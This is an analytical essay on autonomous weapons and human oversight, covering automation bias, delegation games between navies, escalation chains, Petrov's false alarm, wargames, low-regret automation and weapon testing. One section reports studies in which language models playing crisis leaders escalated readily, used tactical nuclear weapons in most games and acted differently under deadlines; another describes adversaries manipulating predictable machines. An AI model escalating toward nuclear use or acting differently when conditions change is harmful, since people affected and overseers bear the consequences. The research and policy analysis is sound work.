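Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. Real soldiers are biased, tired and frightened, and perform worst in danger and uncertainty. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than people do.

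Many critics object on moral grounds that would still apply if machines became more accurate. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, held that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate. Heller replies that weapons don't decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people wrote, so a human has already decided to kill. A human did decide on the rule, but Heyns was concerned with the individual case, and the person who wrote the rule never saw this aircraft.

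Heller is right that the standard should be people as they are. People had a large part in nearly all the errors described earlier, including the bombing of the school in Minab. But a machine that outperforms a person can still do better with that person checking it, if the person has information that the machine lacks. Suppose an officer has one reading from a third sensor, as accurate as the ship's others and independent of them. If he attacked on that reading alone, total regret over the 10,000 tracks would be 148,000, far worse than the software's 9,300. If he used it only to approve or veto the software's proposals, the total would fall to about 3,220.

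People are usually expected to have such knowledge in novel situations. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings described recognition software that handled vehicles in normal positions but misidentified them in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. She concluded that humans should still identify moving or unexpected targets, while weapons could already hit fixed, well-mapped ones more reliably than pilots. Recognition software has improved since then, but in 2026 the accuracy of Shaya's networks still collapsed on unfamiliar scenes. People adapt better, but not reliably. One inquiry counted 130 human errors in the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994. One controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another, who was talking to the fighter pilots, did not know.

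Shared faults are a stronger reason for caution, because an enemy who finds one manoeuvre that fools the software can use it against the whole fleet. A low average error rate in tests offers little protection against that. Human captains vary more, although shared training and orders can make them act alike, as the guidance after Stark may have done. Users can also pick up the software's faults. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after its advice stopped.

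Heller considers the supposed responsibility gap overstated and sees no significant difference in this respect between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. Requiring human approval can make matters worse, because an officer who had ten seconds to decide and no independent information may take the blame for a choice that engineers and senior commanders effectively made.

Cummings and Heller both prefer what they call meaningful human certification to real-time control. In Cummings's version, senior people approve targets and conditions in advance, and a weapon that picks out moving targets must first be shown to perform significantly better than humans in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapon makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Certification gives people more time, but reviewers can still miss errors. In 1999, planners using faulty maps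 confused the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a warehouse about 500 yards away. Reviewers missed the mistake, and an American aircraft bombed the embassy, killing three journalists.

### What gives an approver real influence

The approver's time should be counted from when they understand the proposal, not from when it appears. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which software advises air traffic controllers on landing order. If a controller can't understand the advice quickly enough, it brings no benefit, and the controller may start to ignore the software or follow it blindly. Some decisions leave the approver no useful time. Cummings notes that even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which is one reason defences against rockets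 fire automatically.

More time to review each strike won't help if the decisive choice was made earlier. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested people to target in Gaza, said that officers had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human judgement was how much confidence to require.

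Independent evidence probably matters most. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. But their participants had already committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and most still gave way to it. They had only a fading memory to rely on. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare what they saw with a guide, and far fewer followed bad advice. The tasks and participants differed too much for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests that approvers need evidence to check the advice against. On the warship, that could be a lookout's report, a radio reply or a flight schedule, provided the software has not already used it.

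Officers also need a reason to disagree. An officer who approves a wrong proposal can blame the machine, but one who overrules it and loses the ship cannot. A navy could reduce that imbalance by protecting officers who veto in good faith and by displaying the evidence against each proposal as prominently as the evidence for it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users, but warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

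Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. With the two-flag software, 50 approvals in a row would contain about six mistaken attacks, so an officer with that record is almost certainly not checking properly. With the three-flag software, 50 approvals in a row would contain only about a third of a mistaken attack on average, so supervisors could learn almost nothing from the record. They would have to plant false proposals in exercises to find out whether the officer was paying attention.

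Reviewers need enough time for these checks. If an independent check took 20 minutes per target, the first 1,000 American targets in the war with Iran would have needed about 333 hours of work. That would have taken the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team about 42 eight-hour shifts, whereas 42 analysts could have done it in a day. The trend is towards fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, one American corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That comparison measures output, and doesn't show how many mistakes the smaller team missed that the larger one would have caught.

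## What changes when both sides delegate to fast machines?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the chance that the approaching aircraft is hostile does not depend on the ship's attack threshold. But an enemy commander who works out roughly what makes the ship fire can send aircraft that stay just short of it, so a threshold that would be right if that chance were fixed can be wrong against him. If he has automated his own weapons too, they may react to the ship's mistakes before anyone can explain them.

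### An enemy who knows the threshold

Suppose the ship attacks every track that both of its sensors flag, and some of the 200 hostile pilots among the 10,000 tracks then learn to look like airliners. Each sensor now flags those pilots only 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for harmless aircraft.

| Hostile pilots who imitate airliners | Mistaken attacks | Missed threats | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
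| None | 25 | 20 | 9,300 |
| Half | 25 | 110 | 18,300 |
| All | 25 | 200 | 27,300 |

Never attacking has a total regret of 20,000, and the two-sensor rule has a higher regret than that once about 60 per cent of hostile pilots imitate airliners. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the sensors can't distinguish imitators from airliners and the ship would shoot at more of both. The navy needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as whether an aircraft turns away when ordered to. A hostile pilot can copy an airliner's speed and height, but he can't obey that order without giving up the attack, at least for the moment.

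An enemy may also want the navy to attack by mistake. If the navy would lose its allies by destroying an airliner, the enemy has a reason to make harmless traffic look threatening. The enemy can also cause the opposite error by approaching harmlessly so often that the crew stops expecting an attack. Iraqi pilots apparently had this effect on Stark's crew without intending it.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) calls exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking". He thinks people resist it better because they can ignore an order that makes no sense. In a paper on AI and nuclear stability, RAND (2020) reported that many experts worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs.

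Engineers therefore face a tradeoff, because a predictable weapon is easier to test but also easier for an enemy to exploit. A navy can be less predictable by varying which checks it runs and when. Varying whether it fires on identical evidence would also confuse an enemy, but nobody could justify that to the passengers' families.

### The delegation game

Two rival navies must each choose between slow control, in which an officer approves every shot, and fast control, in which machines respond on their own. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with our navy's first.

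| | The rival is slow | The rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **We are slow** | 0, 0 | −8, −2 |
| **We are fast** | −2, −8 | −5, −5 |

If only one navy is fast, it loses 2 because its machines sometimes make mistakes, and its slow rival loses 8 because it reacts too late in a crisis. If both are fast, each loses 5, because neither has an advantage and their machines can trigger each other.

The game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices in which neither navy gains by changing its own choice alone. If both navies are slow, one that switches to fast lowers its payoff from 0 to −2. If both are fast, one that switches to slow lowers its payoff from −5 to −8. Both navies would prefer to be slow together, but once both are fast, neither can safely slow down first.

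Let q be the probability that the rival is slow. Staying slow has an expected payoff of −8(1 − q), and going fast has one of −2q − 5(1 − q). Staying slow is better when

−8(1 − q) > −2q − 5(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > 0.6. The attack-threshold formula gives the same figure. Staying slow against a fast rival carries a regret of 3, going fast against a slow one carries a regret of 2, and 3/(3 + 2) is 0.6.

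A navy that considers its rival equally likely to be slow or fast should therefore go fast, with an expected payoff of −3.5 instead of −4. Mild distrust is enough for both sides to end up at −5, even if neither is aggressive. This distrust is hard to dispel because a navy can count its rival's ships but can't see from outside whether an officer has to approve each shot.

The problem is worse if a side gains by being the only fast one. Suppose the fast side gains 1 instead of losing 2, perhaps because it can seize disputed waters before its rival responds. Each side then does better by going fast whatever its rival does, getting 1 instead of 0 against a slow rival and −5 instead of −8 against a fast one. In this prisoner's dilemma, both go fast and get −5, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get by staying slow.

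Reassurance can solve the original game, where each navy wants to stay slow if it is confident that the other will, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where a navy gains by going fast even if it knows its rival is slow. A penalty of more than 1 for going fast would make mutual restraint stable again, and a penalty of more than 3 would make slow control a navy's best choice whatever its rival does. Someone would have to detect violations and impose the penalty, which is difficult under any treaty.

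### How one error spreads

A mistaken shot can provoke an automatic reply, which can provoke another. Suppose each action provokes on average r responses from the other side. If r is below 1, one error leads on average to 1/(1 − r) actions in total, counting the error itself. That is two actions when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r exceeds 1, the chain may continue until the weapons run out.

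If officers on both sides stop half the responses, r falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the expected total falls from ten actions to about 1.8. But they have to be quick, because with five seconds between actions, a chain of ten lasts 45 seconds.

A chain of responses can start even between friendly forces. According to Scharre, the day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and the exchange ended there. It might have continued if it had involved two hostile countries whose systems responded automatically.

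The best-known chain reaction among competing programs took place on the stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. US regulators first blamed a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and its interaction with high-speed trading software. That account is disputed. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers have pointed to a combination of causes. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but no outside authority can halt a war in this way.

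### Warning time and the incentive to strike first

The amount of warning a country has affects whether it is tempted to attack first. Suppose starting a war means a loss of 60 for the country, and being attacked first means a loss of 100, because the enemy destroys many of its weapons before it can use them. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so striking first has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.6.

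If the country has enough warning to disperse its forces, its loss from being attacked first might be only 65. It should then strike first only if p is above about 0.92. Shorter warning lowers this threshold and leaves less time to estimate p.

The enemy is doing the same calculation. If he thinks the country may strike first out of fear, he has more reason to strike first, which gives the country more reason to fear him. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A machine that retaliates within seconds might break the cycle by making a surprise attack pointless, but it would also retaliate after a false alarm.

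### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

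Some invented numbers show why the count of missiles mattered. Suppose the chance of an American attack that day was one in 10,000, the system was certain to detect an attack, and it raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The probability of an attack after an alarm would then be about 9 per cent. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while most false alarms show this few, the probability drops to about 0.1 per cent.

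People dispute whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Scharre writes that Petrov "may have saved humanity". *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) describes the word "LAUNCH" on the bunker's screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, doubts the popular story. He argues on his site, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, rather than launch its missiles on a warning alone. The computer sent alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed this one. Podvig thinks that, at worst, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate, and they would not have launched until nuclear weapons exploded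 on Soviet territory. Chatham House also describes a preliminary command as the danger that Petrov's report averted.

Podvig still praises Petrov for having the courage to contradict the computer without knowing what his superiors would do. The computer's designers were proud that it made the assessment instead of a person. Podvig also concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

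If Podvig is right, the incident is at least as good an argument for a slow system as for keeping a human in the loop, the lesson people often draw from it. The Soviet Union could survive a false alarm because its plans did not require a response within minutes, and several groups of people had time to notice the mistake. One careful officer approving launches would have been much weaker protection if the force had needed to fire at once.

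### A wargame with thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a wargame in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and every side had autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, summarises the moves.

China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first human deaths. China replied with a large missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered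 attacking China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

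The moves are clearer evidence of misunderstanding than of the effects of speed. The allies did not understand what the lone destroyer meant, and China seems to have considered unmanned targets safe to attack. However, people seem to have made the decision to sink the submarine deliberately.

RAND expected the least escalation when people make the decisions and machines are at risk, and the most when machines decide and people are at risk. In RAND's game, the allies were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the allies' caution let China choose when to escalate, a similar disadvantage to the one a slow navy has against a fast one in the delegation game. Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so a fast setting can be a threat as well as a defence.

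A single game can reveal a possibility that its designers missed, but it can't show how likely that possibility is, because different players might have ignored the destroyer.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can simulate many more crises if language models, the software behind chatbots, replace the human players. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts.

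*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three language models responded to a crisis near the Taiwan Strait in which an American AI weapon misfires and kills members of China's maritime militia. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

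The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways but not others. They were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of the AI weapon for automated targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the model was a poor substitute for a varied group of people. Describing the AI weapon's accuracy as high or low in the experts' briefing had no detectable effect on their recommendations either.

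In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table shows how far each model escalated in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

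| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, because the simulation represented accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more violent one. The opponent saw the action without knowing it was accidental. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

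GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently under deadlines. Against other models it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. Payne warns that a model which looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

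No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Nuclear threats and attacks did not work well as deterrents, since opponents backed down after only about a quarter of them.

These models would probably use nuclear weapons less readily outside these games than the 95 per cent figure suggests. The games had winners and losers, and the briefings described some leaders as inclined to take risks. One scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. No human players faced the same briefings, so the experiment can't show that people would have been more restrained. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His games are more relevant to a staff that asks a model for advice under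 a deadline than to weapons that react within seconds.

### Can fast machines calm a crisis?

Reliable automation could also make war less likely. If sensors and software can distinguish a real attack from a false alarm, and automatic defences can blunt a real one, a country loses less by waiting. In the first-strike example, lowering a country's loss when attacked first from 100 to 65 made war less likely. In the delegation game, if reliability reduced each fast navy's loss from 5 to 1, it would hardly matter that neither dared to slow down.

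*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a version of this argument. It objects that the claim that AI will cause "flash wars" rests on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody has tested it. It adds that wars are rare, so software trained on past crises should be slow to conclude that a war has begun.

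In 2023 CSIS ran an experiment with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI. In the first round, the groups' responses to a crisis did not differ significantly. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. With about 15 people in each group, it would usually miss any difference smaller than about 50 percentage points. It also varied what players knew about the rival's AI, while people made every decision at human speed. Players who lacked this information wanted more diplomatic contact because they thought the crisis would be more stable if each side understood the other's AI. CSIS itself expects gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation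 more likely once fighting has started.

Automation calms a crisis only if both sides believe it is reliable and neither thinks it makes a first strike safe. An air defence that protects a country from surprise also protects it from retaliation, which may frighten its rival into acting early.

Some precautions don't depend on trusting the rival. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, about encounters between American and Chinese drones and unmanned vessels. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. The arithmetic of chain reactions supports their conclusion. If r is 0.9 and one side halves its own automatic responses while its rival changes nothing, the expected chain shrinks from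 ten actions to two or three.

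## How can a machine's authority be matched to the cost of its errors?

Cyber defenders receive more warnings than people can read, so they let software act alone in some cases and require a person in others. *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes one way to choose. Defenders automate an action if it would do little harm even when the assessment behind it is wrong. A navy can't copy the method directly, but it can also start with how much harm an error would do instead of how confident the software is.

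### The low-regret method

The laboratory sorts actions by their benefit and by their regret, which is the disruption they might cause. The benefit is higher when the threat is confirmed and well understood.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit** | Lock an account after repeated failed logins: automate, as most organisations already do | Block a compromised website that staff need for their work: keep human oversight |
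| **Low benefit** | Block a suspicious address that nobody in the organisation has ever visited: automate next | Any disruptive action against an unconfirmed threat: investigate first |

The bottom left cell is unusual because the laboratory recommends automation there despite weak evidence. This fits the attack-threshold formula, in which the threshold falls towards zero as the harm from a mistaken action approaches zero.

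Frick, who works at the laboratory, says the software first discards warnings that look like false alarms and those that existing tools already deal with. It sends an analyst any warning about an address on a list the organisation is known to use. For the rest, it searches the logs and blocks the address if nobody has ever contacted it. In the laboratory's own pilot, the logs showed no contact with the address for up to 99 per cent of the warnings that were not false alarms. That is the pilot's best result, so other organisations may do worse.

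Some of this applies to the warship. Software could record the approaching aircraft's track, sound an alarm, and call the aircraft on both civil and military frequencies without human approval. An automatic call would have helped on Stark, where the challenge came too late, and on Vincennes, where most challenges went out on a frequency the airliner couldn't receive. But an action short of firing can still be high-regret. Locking a targeting radar onto an aircraft looks like the start of an attack, as it did to the F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot radar in 2003.

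*Low-Regret Response Actions* (Watson and Hancock, 2018) suggests asking analysts which missing fact would have shown that an action was low-regret, then checking whether the organisation already has it. In air defence, the most valuable fact is whether anyone is aboard the target. Where regret stays high, the paper recommends prevention over automated response. For a ship, that could mean staying away from civil air routes or carrying decoys.

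Lethal force, unlike a block on an address, cannot be undone, and the method mostly ignores the harm of failing to act. An address that nobody has visited is safe to block because nobody will miss it, but an aircraft the ship has never seen before may carry 300 people. No-strike lists are the military counterpart of the list of protected addresses, but they protect only what someone has entered correctly. The database behind the Minab strike still listed the school as a military site.

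### How much harm before someone intervenes?

A commander can scale a machine's authority to the harm it could do before a person stops it. The expected harm is

attacks per hour × hours until someone intervenes × share of attacks that are mistaken × regret of each mistake.

If the ship's software makes ten attacks an hour, 2 per cent of them are mistaken, and the officers need half an hour to notice a problem and stop it, the expected harm with a regret of 300 is

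10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 300 = 30.

A mistaken shot might have a regret of only 3 when the software is used against rockets over empty ground. The expected harm is then 0.3, even though the software is no more accurate.

Whether 30 in harm is too much depends on how much the alternative would cause. In that half hour the software makes five attacks, and on average 4.9 of them are against real threats. Suppose an officer had to approve each attack and caught every mistake, but the delay let through one real threat in 20. If a missed threat counts as 100 in harm, he would prevent 30 and the delay would cause about 25, so requiring his approval would be worthwhile. If he caught only 80 per cent of the mistakes, he would prevent 24, slightly less than the delay would cause. Against the rockets, even an officer who caught every mistake would prevent only 0.3, while the delay would still cause about 25,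 assuming that a missed rocket is as bad as a missed aircraft.

The time an error lasts includes the time people take to notice it. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to Scharre, the operators were watching throughout but took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. If the ship's officers also needed two hours and 20 minutes, the expected harm would rise from 30 to 140.

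The amount of ammunition a weapon carries also limits the harm its errors can do. Scharre compares weapons that could use the same seeker to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator already suspects is there. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself with its target, can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is far more likely to find something that only resembles a radar. Each can hit only one wrong target, whereas a reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it had fired them all.

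The formula gives an average, but a machine that has broken down may get every attack wrong. Five mistaken attacks at 300 each would produce a regret of 1,500. Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person could correct it. A commander needs to know both the average and the damage potential, because a system with a low average regret could still do disastrous harm in half an hour.

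### When many weapons share a fault

A fault shared by many weapons makes a very large loss much more likely than independent errors would, even when the average number of mistaken attacks is the same. The table compares two fleets of 100 weapons, in which each weapon makes one attack with a 2 per cent chance of error. Errors are independent in the first fleet, while in the second a single fault causes either every weapon to err or none.

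| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistaken attacks | 2 | 2 |
| Average total regret | 600 | 600 |
| Chance of no mistaken attacks | 13% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |

The more dangerous fleet will usually have the better error record, because it makes no errors in 98 of every 100 operations. Even if the fault causes only a tenth of the mistakes, the chance of ten or more mistaken attacks is still about 1 in 500.

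Scharre gives an example from aviation of a shared fault. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all of their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

A navy can limit the harm from a fault shared by its weapons by sending them in groups. If ten of 100 weapons attack first and someone checks what they hit before releasing the rest, the fault causes ten mistaken attacks instead of 100. The check gives the enemy time to act, and it works only if someone can see the results. Installing different software on different weapons might also help, but Shaya's experiments suggest that different networks can depend on the same misleading background.

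### Limits on targets, area and time

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a framework that climate scientists use to assess risk. The framework covers the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and which safeguards are in place. A weapon's payload, range and endurance add to the hazard. Safeguards include time limits, remote deactivation and geofences, which keep a weapon inside a set area.

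Each of these safeguards lowers a part of the harm calculation, and most of them give something up.

| Control | What it lowers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only certain targets, such as missiles | Share of mistakes, and the regret of each | Protection from other threats |
| Stay inside a set area | Share of mistakes, if few harmless objects are there | Targets outside the area |
| Stop after a set time | Number of attacks, and reliance on old information | Targets that appear late |
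| Stop after a set number of attacks | Harm before a person looks | Defence against a large raid |
| Let an operator abort | Time until intervention | Simplicity, since an enemy can jam or hack the link |

Restricting the area where a weapon may operate can work very well because it can raise the share of tracks that are hostile. If one track in five is hostile instead of one in 50, the share of the sensor's flags that are false falls from 72 to 17 per cent. A weapon with a poor sensor may therefore be acceptable in a stretch of sea that civilians have left but unacceptable a few miles away, where they remain.

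An abort option is useful only if the operator can see the target and has somewhere harmless to send the weapon. In April 1999, an American F-15E crew guided a bomb by video towards a suspected radar site in Serbia. The picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A later review of the tape showed a church and no identifiable radar.

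Automatic safeguards can work alongside human ones. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, automatically marks a no-fire zone around every friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms each target. The software tracks aircraft more reliably than people could, and the person can react to situations the system's designers didn't foresee.

Blanchard and colleagues argue that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. This is reasonable when something physical limits the impact, such as a very small warhead or a short range. Without such a limit, the impact is unpredictable too.

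### Is holding fire always the safe default?

Designers often assume that a machine should hold fire when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre distinguishes three defaults for this situation. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, a "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. Even a fail-safe weapon can do great harm if the approved list is wrong, and a fail-safe missile would still have hit the school in Minab.

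Holding fire is the better default in some situations and much the worse one in others, as the expected regrets show.

| Situation when contact fails | Chance that it is hostile | Expected regret of holding fire | Expected regret of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft near a ship, no readings yet | 2% | 2 | 294 |
| Aircraft near a ship, two independent flags | 88% | 88 | 36 |
| Unmanned object near a ship, either a missile or a decoy | 90% | 90 | 0.1 |
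| Aircraft near an uncrewed drone, two independent flags | 88% | 4 | 36 |

In the last row, losing the drone carries a regret of 5. A drone with that value should fire on a possible airliner only if the aircraft is more than 98 per cent likely to be hostile. Navies can therefore make uncrewed weapons much more restrained than crewed ships, since nobody dies if an uncrewed weapon is destroyed. Scharre thinks limited self-defence may still be warranted. That is easier to accept if the drone uses jamming or if the attacker is also uncrewed.

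A restrained default can also be easy to undo. The Army put its Patriot batteries on standby after the Tornado shootdown, but one order to make ready removed that protection just before a battery shot down the F/A-18.

A better default for a ship's defences could be to keep firing at missiles but hold fire against anything that might have people aboard. The difficulty would then be telling the two apart, which Patriot's software failed to do with the Tornado.

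### What testing can show

All these calculations need an error rate, and a very low one is hard to demonstrate. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Testers therefore need about 3,000 error-free trials to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial produces an error, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

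An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre points out that even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 could then mean hundreds of friendly aircraft shot down. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million error-free trials.

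The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the weapon will fight. Running the same scenario 3,000 times mostly shows that the weapon can handle that scenario. Extra tests on familiar scenes would not have revealed how badly Shaya's networks did on new ones. An enemy will look for conditions that the testers left out. A software update can invalidate the earlier trials unless engineers can show that it doesn't affect how the weapon chooses targets.

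Running the software silently alongside human crews is an inexpensive way to get more realistic evidence. If a hundred ships each encountered 30 harmless aircraft a day, they would collect 3,000 cases daily. Many would be the same airliners on the same routes, so they would count as fewer than 3,000 independent trials. They would also test only for false alarms, not for missed attacks.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for missing data. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests the engineers' estimate was closer.

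Organisations can make dangerous systems much safer without proving exactly how often they fail. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then began a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction. Over the next 40 years it lost only one submarine, which the programme had not certified. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to all their autonomous weapons.

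### CNA's 13 dimensions of risk

Calculations can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of, so a checklist is a useful complement. For *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), a CNA study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and anything that nobody could test or act on, they had 565 questions, which they grouped into 13 dimensions.

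Several dimensions match the factors discussed above: whether autonomy is necessary, how far operators can adjust it, how long and how widely the weapon operates, whether protected people or objects are present, whether commanders can keep control, and whether the tests were adequate. Others deal with the people and institutions around the weapon, namely legal accountability, teamwork between humans and machines, training, shared terminology, and civil rights. The last two cover the records kept during development and those kept during operation.

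Stumborg and colleagues want buyers to turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders to use them before a mission as pilots use a pre-flight checklist. Such requirements would be better than asking a contractor to build something "ethical", because a tester can check whether a weapon records its decisions or shuts down on command.

The list's main weakness is that it is unranked and most of its questions have yes-or-no answers, so a weapon could pass 564 of them and fail the one that matters. Stumborg and colleagues deliberately left the questions unranked because their importance depends on the mission. They also point out that the number of documents raising a concern is a bad guide to its importance, since only two mentioned the ability to recognise a surrender. They had good reason not to publish one ranking for every weapon, but a commander still has to decide which failures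 should stop a particular mission.

The same "yes" on the checklist can also cover very different risks. A weapon that an operator can shut down in two seconds and one that takes half an hour both have a shutdown option, but the second can do 900 times as much harm before it stops. The checklist is therefore more useful for identifying which factors to measure than for deciding whether a weapon is safe enough.

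### Advance control directives

Someone also has to record the limits a machine operates under and take responsibility for them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises a machine's actions before a mission. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt intends it for machines that act too fast for people to follow, do so little for so long that nobody can stay attentive, or are out of contact.

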